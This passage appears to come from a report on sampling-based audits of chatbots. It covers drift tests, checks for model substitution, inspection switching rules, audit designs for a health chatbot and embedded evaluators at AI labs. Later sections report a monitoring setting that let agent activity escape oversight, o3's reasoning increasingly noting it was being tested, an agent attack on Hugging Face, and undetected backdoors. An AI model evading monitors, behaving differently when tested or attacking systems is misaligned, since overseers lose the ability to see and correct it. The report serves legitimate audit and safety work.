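A single changed answer is weak evidence that a system has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes database code from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggests that the provider had silently changed its infrastructure. But random variation could also explain the failure. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), an earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 found that the same version of each model gave inconsistent answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

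Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, compare many answers instead:

1. The auditor chooses a set of queries and a way to score the behavior from 0 to 1, such as a toxicity score.
2. The original model answers the queries, and its scores become the baseline.
3. Later, the current model answers the same queries.
4. A small neural network bets on how the two sets of scores differ, using only the pairs it has already seen.
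5. The auditor raises the alarm if the wealth from these bets, which starts at 1, ever reaches 20.

As with the other betting tests, the auditor can check the wealth at any time and still keep the risk of a false alarm to 5%. Each pair of answers multiplies the wealth by

[1 + φ(old score) − φ(new score)] / exp(ε)

Here φ is the network's output and ε is the amount of change the auditor will tolerate. Suppose ε is zero, and φ is 0.2 for harmless answers and −0.2 for toxic ones. The wealth is multiplied by 1.4 if the old answer was harmless and the new one is toxic, and by 0.6 if the reverse is true. An unchanged model would produce both cases equally often. Nine pairs of the first kind and none of the second would raise the alarm.

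Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three small models in stages. For Llama 3, the test detected even the smallest changes almost 80% of the time within 2,000 queries, and larger changes took fewer. When they compared each original model with itself, false alarms stayed below 5%. They also trained Llama 3 on five sets of unrelated tasks, such as writing code. This made it more toxic, and with a low tolerance the test detected the change every time within 4,000 queries. When they replaced Llama 3 with a better translator, the test nearly always detected the difference after 100 queries, so an alarm does not necessarily mean that behavior has become worse.

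The test needed so few queries partly because every answer had a toxicity score, so even mild answers contributed evidence. An auditor who can only count failures needs more. By the earlier formula for comparing two systems, an auditor would need about 1,140 queries for each version to detect that the health chatbot's missing warnings had doubled from 2% to 4%, and more than 10,000 to detect a tenfold rise in missed emergencies, from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. Richter and colleagues also warn that their test is not designed to find isolated changes such as a backdoor, which may never appear in general testing.

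Repeating the test increases the risk of a false alarm. Twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 5% risk, have up to a 46% chance of producing at least one false alarm in a year. Raising the threshold from 20 to 240 keeps the risk for the whole year to 5%.

### Checking which model is answering

A provider can cut costs by secretly using a cheaper model than the one it advertises, which *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls model substitution. Even if only 5% of the health chatbot's conversations went to a model that missed one emergency in 500, the number of missed emergencies would rise from 100 a month to 195.

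Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, describe a check called IRIS that prompts a model for random digits or strings and uses only its answers. Language models are poor at producing random output, and each produces its own patterns, which a classifier can learn to recognize. An answer that would be unusual for the advertised model is called a "tell".

Suppose the provider sends a share e of requests to the substitute, which gives a tell with probability q. In the easy case, the advertised model almost never gives one, so a single tell is enough to raise the alarm. For a 95% detection probability, the auditor needs about

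n = 3 / (e × q)

In the hard case, the advertised model also gives tells, with some probability p, so the auditor has to notice a small increase in their rate. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing the substitution, that takes about

n = 10.8 × p(1 − p) / [e² × (q − p)²]

The table assumes that q is 60% and, in the hard case, that p is 10%.

| Share of requests going to the substitute | Queries, easy case | Queries, hard case |
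|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 390 |
| 5% | 100 | 1,560 |
| 1% | 500 | 39,000 |

Halving the share of substituted answers doubles the number of queries needed in the easy case but quadruples it in the hard one. In tests on 17 models, Zhang and colleagues found that detecting a 5% share typically took about 64 queries. They counted a share as detected when a batch containing substituted answers looked more suspicious than an honest batch 95% of the time.

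Even in the easy case, the auditor must first show that the advertised model almost never gives a tell. The risk of a false alarm over 100 queries stays below 5% only if the model gives a tell less than once in 2,000 answers. By the rule of three, confirming this takes about 6,000 answers from a trusted copy of the model, though the auditor can reuse them in later checks.

The version of IRIS that Zhang and colleagues tested most widely uses 80 queries and allows for some tells from the advertised model. It detected a 30% share 85% of the time but a 5% share only 11% of the time. These figures leave out 54 of the 272 model pairs, in which the two models were closely related or the advertised model's answers were not distinctive enough. The false alarm rate averaged 1.7% but was 56% for one pair.

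An alarm also does not prove that the provider cheated. Zhang and colleagues could tell apart companies hosting the same open model in 14 of 15 pairs, because of differences in numerical precision and software. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers also use different temperatures and default system prompts. The auditor should therefore ask the provider for an explanation before accusing it of substitution.

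A dishonest provider could recognize the test, especially if it asks for random digits, and send those requests to the real model. As a stronger check, the provider can label each version with a code computed from its contents, so that an auditor can later confirm that nothing has changed. Abraham and Bucknall found only one host, Replicate, that did this.

### Switching between levels of inspection

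Auditors can't afford a full audit after every small update. Factories have a similar problem with long series of lots, and their inspectors adjust the amount of testing to the supplier's record. Inspection starts at the normal level and changes under these rules, which the U.S. Department of Defense set out in 1989:

| Change | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Two of five or fewer consecutive lots fail |
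| Tightened to normal | Five consecutive lots pass |
| Normal to reduced | Ten consecutive lots pass with few defects in total, production is steady, and reduced inspection seems desirable |
| Reduced to normal | One lot fails or barely passes, or production becomes irregular |
| Tightened to no further acceptance | Five lots in total fail under tightened inspection |

The current international standard requires a score of at least 30 points for the move to reduced inspection, according to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*. The 2026 edition also lets inspectors skip randomly chosen lots from suppliers who qualify. ISO says the rules are meant to protect the buyer when quality falls and to reward consistently good quality with cheaper inspection.

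For a chatbot updated monthly, each update should count as a lot. A factory can send back a bad lot, but nobody can take back a month of bad medical advice, so the auditor should test each update before release, for example by replaying recent conversations. With a tolerable failure rate of 1%, the three levels might look like this:

| Level | Conversations | Failures allowed | Chance of passing with a 1% failure rate | Chance of passing with a 0.2% failure rate |
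|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced | 299 | 1 | 20% | 88% |
| Normal | 628 | 2 | 5% | 87% |
| Tightened | 1,160 | 4 | 1% | 91% |

The normal plan should allow a few failures, because the switching rules amplify its errors. With this plan, a chatbot with a 0.2% failure rate has about a 13% chance of moving to tightened inspection within five months. If the normal plan were 299 conversations with no failures allowed, the chance would be about 74%.

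The factory rules also need changes to suit monthly updates, because they respond slowly. A chatbot that failed every audit would take two months to reach tightened inspection and another five before testing stopped. The auditor should therefore block any update that fails, and move to tightened inspection after a single confirmed missed emergency. Even for a chatbot that passed every audit, reduced inspection would cut the first year's grading by only 9%, because the chatbot would spend ten months at the normal level.

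A new model is more like a new production process than another lot from the same process, so the old model's good record is weak evidence about the new one. The auditor should return to normal inspection after any change of model or any major change to the system prompt or safeguards, and use reduced inspection only for minor updates.

A developer who knows the rules could exploit them by saving a risky change for a period of reduced inspection, when a version with a 1% failure rate is four times as likely to pass. They could also divide a major change into several minor ones, or submit a poor version once every five months, since failures that far apart don't trigger the two-in-five rule. Keeping the rules secret would remove the reward for good quality, so it is better to publish them, give randomly chosen minor updates an unannounced normal or tightened audit, and compare each version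 with the one that last passed a normal audit. That comparison keeps small changes from adding up unnoticed.

### Which queries to keep and which to replace

If an auditor changes all the queries between audits, a different failure rate may reflect only the new queries. But reusing the same queries lets the developer train the model to pass them. Keeping the queries private does not rule this out, because the provider receives each one when the auditor sends it. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests and giving private tests to qualified outsiders, but acknowledge that this will not entirely prevent developers from optimizing for the test.

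*RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on both a persistent set and a fresh one. An auditor can do this with three groups of queries:

- A fixed core, for comparing versions.
- Sealed queries of the same kind, each for use in only one audit.
- A new random sample from recent real use, for estimating the current failure rate.

For example, a doctor could write 1,500 queries in which users play down the signs of a heart attack. The auditor randomly divides them into a core of 300 and four sealed sets of 300, then uses the core and a different sealed set in each quarterly audit, so the queries last a year. If the doctor charges $20 per query, they cost $30,000 in total.

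Because the division is random, the core and the sealed sets should have similar failure rates. If both rates fall from 5% to 1%, the developer has probably fixed the problem for this kind of query. If only the core's rate falls, the model has probably learned those particular queries. With 300 queries in each group, the auditor has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 5% and 1%. When the sealed sets run out, the auditor should write a new batch of queries and run the old and new cores once on the same version of the system, so that later results can be compared with earlier ones.

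The core can also show where behavior has changed. *RADE* proposes measuring the share of queries for which two versions choose different types of outcome, such as answering, refusing or passing the user to a person. This can reveal changes that don't affect the overall failure rate. For example, if 2% of queries go from safe to unsafe and another 2% go the other way, the failure rate stays the same but the measure is 4%. The auditor should first run the old version twice to see how often its type of outcome differs between runs. The measure misses changes in content when the type of outcome stays the same, such as when both versions of a chatbot answer but the new one recommends a dangerous dose.

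Queries that exposed earlier failures belong in a separate list, which the auditor should use only to check that a fix still works.

The auditor should save every answer with the date, the model version the service reports and any known settings. If the grader is a language model, it may also change between audits. The auditor can then have the new grader mark a sample of the saved answers to check whether an apparent change in the chatbot is really a change in the grading.

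## Recommended audit designs for three purposes

An auditor of the health chatbot may want to check for common failures, measure how often failures happen, or search for failures that nobody has reported. The table gives the design this report recommends for each purpose, though these recommendations are not an established standard. The costs assume that a doctor takes five minutes and charges $10 to read a conversation, a model grades an answer for 20 cents, and an investigator charges $100 an hour.

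| | Spot check | Rate measurement | Adversarial investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 300 whole conversations from last month | About 6,200 whole conversations, containing about 30,000 answers | 200 opening queries on 40 hypotheses, then about 1,000 more on leads |
| Answers per query | The one on record | The one on record | One at first, then 20 for each promising query |
| Turns | As many as the conversation had | As many as the conversation had | One to 40, with at least two conversations per hypothesis passing turn 15 |
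| Selection | At random from all use | At random within three groups | By hypothesis, then by what earlier answers revealed |
| Grading | One doctor reads everything; another rereads the failures and 50 other conversations | A model grades every answer; doctors check all the flags and 1,500 unflagged conversations | The investigator grades, and a doctor confirms each finding |
| Stopping rule | Read all 300 | Grade the whole sample, but report any confirmed missed emergency at once | Search for four weeks, then measure up to five findings on 300 logged conversations each |
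| Rough cost | $3,600 | $27,000 | $35,000 |

The chance of seeing each of the chatbot's three faults at least once depends heavily on the design.

| Fault | Spot check | Rate measurement | Adversarial investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing warning (2% of conversations) | Over 99% | Nearly 100% | Very likely |
| Missed emergency (one in 10,000) | 3% | Nearly 100% | Likely if a hypothesis covers it |
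| Contradiction after turn ten (one in 1,000) | 26% | Nearly 100% | Likely if a hypothesis covers it |

The last column has no percentages because the result depends on what the investigator thinks of trying.

### The spot check

If the owner tolerates missing warnings in up to 5% of conversations, the auditor can accept the chatbot when warnings are missing from eight or fewer of the sampled conversations. A chatbot that omits warnings in 5% of conversations would have about a 3% chance of passing, and one that omits them in 2% would have an 85% chance. If the chatbot misses even one emergency, the auditor should set this rule aside and investigate.

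If they found six missing warnings and no missed emergencies, auditors could report, "In October, between 0.7% and 4.3% of conversations lacked the warning, and missed emergencies affected fewer than 1% (95% confidence)." The 1% limit is 100 times the actual rate of missed emergencies, so readers should not take it as reassurance.

### The rate measurement

The auditor draws conversations at random from three groups and weights the results by each group's share of real use:

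- 3,000 of the 20,000 conversations that a keyword filter flags for possible signs of a heart attack or stroke
- 600 of the 49,000 others that pass the tenth turn
- 2,600 of the remaining 931,000.

This sample should contain about 13 missed emergencies and 15 contradictions. Without the groups, 30,000 answers would come from about 7,500 conversations, and a model grader that catches 90% of failures would have only a 49% chance of flagging at least one missed emergency.

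If the grader also wrongly flags 1% of good answers, doctors will have about 440 flags to check, about 300 of which will be false. A second doctor should independently check the flags from the keyword group. Of the 1,500 unflagged conversations that doctors read, 1,000 should come from the keyword group. If doctors find no missed emergencies in those 1,000, the grader is unlikely to have missed more than six in the whole group.

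The result might justify saying, "In October, about 2% of conversations lacked the warning (95% interval 1.4–2.6%). Doctors confirmed 12 missed emergencies in 3,000 conversations that mentioned possible signs of a heart attack or stroke. They found none in the other conversations sampled, but the rate among such conversations could still be as high as one in 800." The sample includes too few of these other conversations to support a claim that the overall rate is below one in 10,000.

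### The adversarial investigation

Before the search starts, a colleague should write five faults into the system prompt of a copy of the chatbot and give the investigator two days to look for them. The share found is a rough guide to how much weight to give a later search that finds no faults. It is only rough because finding four of five is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 28% to 99%, and faults created by written instructions may be easier to find than natural ones.

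The auditor should set aside money for measurement at the start, or the search will use it up. For each finding, the auditor writes a filter to select similar logged conversations, then draws 300 of them at random for doctors to read. This works well when the investigation has narrowed down where a fault occurs. For example, if the auditor has found that the chatbot misses emergencies that people describe indirectly, 300 such conversations should contain about 15 missed emergencies, while 300 from the broader keyword group would contain one or two.

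The sentence would then read, "The chatbot sometimes tells people with signs of a heart attack or stroke to wait. It did so in 15 of 300 logged conversations in which people described those signs indirectly (95% interval 2.8–8.1%)." If the auditor finds nothing, the auditor can report only how long the search lasted, what it covered and how many planted faults the same investigator found.

### A combined design

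An auditor with about $50,000 should combine the three, using wide samples to decide where to look closely.

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| 1. Doctors read 500 random conversations | $5,000 |
| 2. A model grades 30,000 answers from the three groups, and doctors check the flags | $10,000 |
| 3. An investigator follows leads for three weeks, with help from a doctor | $15,000 |
| 4. Doctors read 300 new logged conversations for each of up to five findings | $15,000 |
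| 5. Doctors read another 500 random conversations | $5,000 |

Suppose the model flags a conversation in which the chatbot forgot at turn 14 that the user was pregnant. The investigator can then build conversations in which users mention a pregnancy, an allergy or a kidney problem early and ask about medicines later. About half the hypotheses should come from the first two steps, and the rest from complaints, new features and incidents at other companies. Step 4 should use new conversations because reusing the ones that suggested a finding would inflate its estimated rate.

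A fifth of the budget goes to 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, whatever the investigator finds. These give an unbiased estimate of how often common failures occur, and an upper limit of about 0.3% on the rate of any kind of failure that doctors don't see in them. Holding back 500 of them until the end also tests the search. If those 500 reveal a fairly common fault that the investigator never considered, the list of hypotheses was too narrow.

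The combined design leaves out the check of 1,500 unflagged conversations, so step 2 provides leads and minimum counts but not reliable rates. An owner who needs reliable rates should add that check.

### Smaller and larger budgets

| Budget | Design |
|---|---|
| $4,000 | The spot check alone |
| $15,000 | 500 random conversations, one week of investigation, and 500 logged conversations to measure one or two findings |
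| $50,000 | The combined design |
| $90,000 | The combined design, plus a test of whether missed emergencies are rarer than one in 10,000 |

To pass the extra test in the last row, a chatbot must have no confirmed missed emergencies in about 33,300 random conversations. This sample size allows for a grader that overlooks 10% of missed emergencies. The present chatbot would almost certainly fail, while a chatbot with a tenth as many missed emergencies would pass about 74% of the time.

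An auditor who is short of money should first stop measuring the rate of faults that the developer will fix anyway. A chatbot that tells people with heart attacks to wait needs fixing whether it does so 50 or 150 times a month. Next, the auditor can halve the number of model-graded answers, which saves about $5,000 and makes the intervals about 40% wider, and then shorten the investigation. The auditor should cut the random conversations last, because they are the only protection against faults that nobody suspected, and should never leave the flags unchecked.

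### What to report

A reader needs the following to judge an audit:

- the version of the system, the dates, the system prompt and safeguards if known, and whether the auditor used the product itself or a programming interface
- the population that the conclusion is about, and how many records the auditor left out and why
- who chose the queries, how, and the chance of selection in each group
- the number of queries, answers per query and turns, plus tool calls and running time for agents
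- the definition of a failure, the tolerable rate and the stopping rule, with the date the auditor fixed them and any later changes
- who or what graded the answers, how many grades people checked and how many were wrong
- counts of failures with intervals, and the number of missing answers
- for a search, the hours spent, the hypotheses tried, the planted faults found, and any signs that the model recognized a test
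- what access the auditor asked for and did not get, who paid, and who could change or block the report.

Published standards exist for parts of this list. STREAM, from 2025, covers the reporting of chemical and biological evaluations. AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, covers the conditions under which evaluators work.

### Signs that an audit claims too much

Most exaggerated claims drop a limit that the sample imposed. These invented examples show the usual forms.

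| Claim | What the sample supports |
|---|---|
| "It never misses an emergency," after 300 clean random conversations | It misses emergencies in fewer than 1% of conversations |
| "It fails 5% of heart attack patients," after 300 queries written by a doctor | It fails on 5% of queries like that doctor's |
| "We tested 30,000 answers," when these came from 30 questions | Perhaps as much as 300 independent answers would |
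| "It is safe in long conversations," after five turns | Nothing about the sixth turn or later |
| "The update halved the failures," after they fell from six in 300 to three in 300 | The failure rate may not have changed |
| "Independent experts found no problems," when the company chose the transcripts | Those transcripts contained no problems that the experts noticed |

It is also a warning sign if a number from the reporting list is missing, such as the answers per query or the share of grades that people checked.

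### What outside evaluators can do in late 2026

Most outside evaluators could not do the spot check or the rate measurement on a leading company's chatbot, because they have no access to its logs. They can use public conversations instead, but their results then describe only those conversations. They can run an adversarial investigation on any chatbot open to the public, except for the last step of measuring each finding in real use.

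Time is often short too. According to Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, Apollo had three days with a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra and could see its written reasoning on only two of them. An evaluator can automate thousands of runs in that time, but a person still has to do some of the thinking. One person working through 40 hypotheses would have 36 minutes for each, compared with four hours in the design above.

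Companies may also limit the number of queries. According to one answer in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), evaluators get higher quotas than the public but still have explicit caps on their requests. In another answer, a company offers not to keep records of evaluators' tests, on request and where technically feasible. An auditor who plans to reuse private queries should ask for this.

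Testing a near-final version leaves another gap, because the company may change the model before release. The auditor can partly close it by rerunning a few hundred of the same queries on the released version.

The law does little to settle these questions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). That wording covers who does the testing but doesn't by itself set how many queries they must run. The paper also cites an Illinois law that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but that audit checks the company's compliance with the law rather than sampling its models' behavior.

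### The case for working inside the company

In an embedded assessment, evaluators work inside the company with access to its systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues argue that this lets them examine risks that depend on how the company uses its own models. In March 2026, one person from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent three weeks at Anthropic testing the software that monitors its AI agents. METR found that changing a single setting made the software misidentify an agent's activity, so that much of it could escape monitoring. An outsider could not have discovered this by sending queries to a finished model.

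Embedded evaluators can also watch a model change during training. Charnock and colleagues report that the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model mentioned being tested in 2% of cases at one stage of a training run and in more than 20% later on. Some misbehavior may become less visible as training continues, so an evaluator who sees only the finished model could miss it. Embedding evaluators also lets companies share sensitive material on their own computers without sending it outside.

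This work can cost far more than the designs for the health chatbot. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but they couldn't query the model involved. Their analysis of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries used roughly $400,000 of model time, eight times the combined design's total budget.

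Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to host embedded evaluators. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations.

| Evaluator | Work | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months examining whether models try to subvert human control | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
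| METR | Looks for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analyzes models' internals during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Even the smallest of these gives evaluators much more than three days. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes work covering training, testing and internal use, and Apollo may explain publicly what limited it.

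The agreements are still narrower than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale objects that only two of the evaluators seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of evaluators but agrees that the access falls short of the promise.

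### Doubts about independence

OpenAI also influences what the evaluators can sample. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will see a handful of models, selected tests and many past transcripts. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. If OpenAI also picks the transcripts, evaluators can't use them to calculate a failure rate for all its internal use, even if they read thousands carefully. Embedded evaluators should therefore ask to draw their own random sample from the full logs. METR has more freedom here because it can set its own priorities within the chosen training run.

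Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves its staff, pays for its computing and can request that it remove confidential information. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and whether any removals affected its conclusions, and an OpenAI oversight committee will get the full version. These terms help readers judge the report, but a favorable public report will contain no results about OpenAI's internal-only models, which may be its most capable.

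In September, more than 100 researchers and organization leaders signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It calls for evaluators who control their own reports, several organizations with different expertise, openness about methods and terms, protection from retaliation, and the same access as senior staff doing similar work. Some signatories lead organizations that would do this work and so would benefit from more of it, but the conditions would also make those organizations easier for others to check.

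Evaluators who work at a company for a long time may become reluctant to criticize it. Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues based elsewhere review the findings. They also mention contracts that would let a company withdraw before publication. Such contracts would be a serious mistake, because companies could bury bad reports and the public would see a biased sample of audits. In its principles, OpenAI asks for time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is reasonable for dangerous flaws, as long as the report gives the failure rates before and after the fix.

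The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* found that companies had not publicly linked a specific and proportionate response to 154 of 179 outside findings that pointed to significant risks. Companies may have fixed some of these problems without announcing it, but outsiders cannot tell which. The auditor's contract should therefore include a retest of every serious finding, using both the queries that failed and new ones of the same kind.
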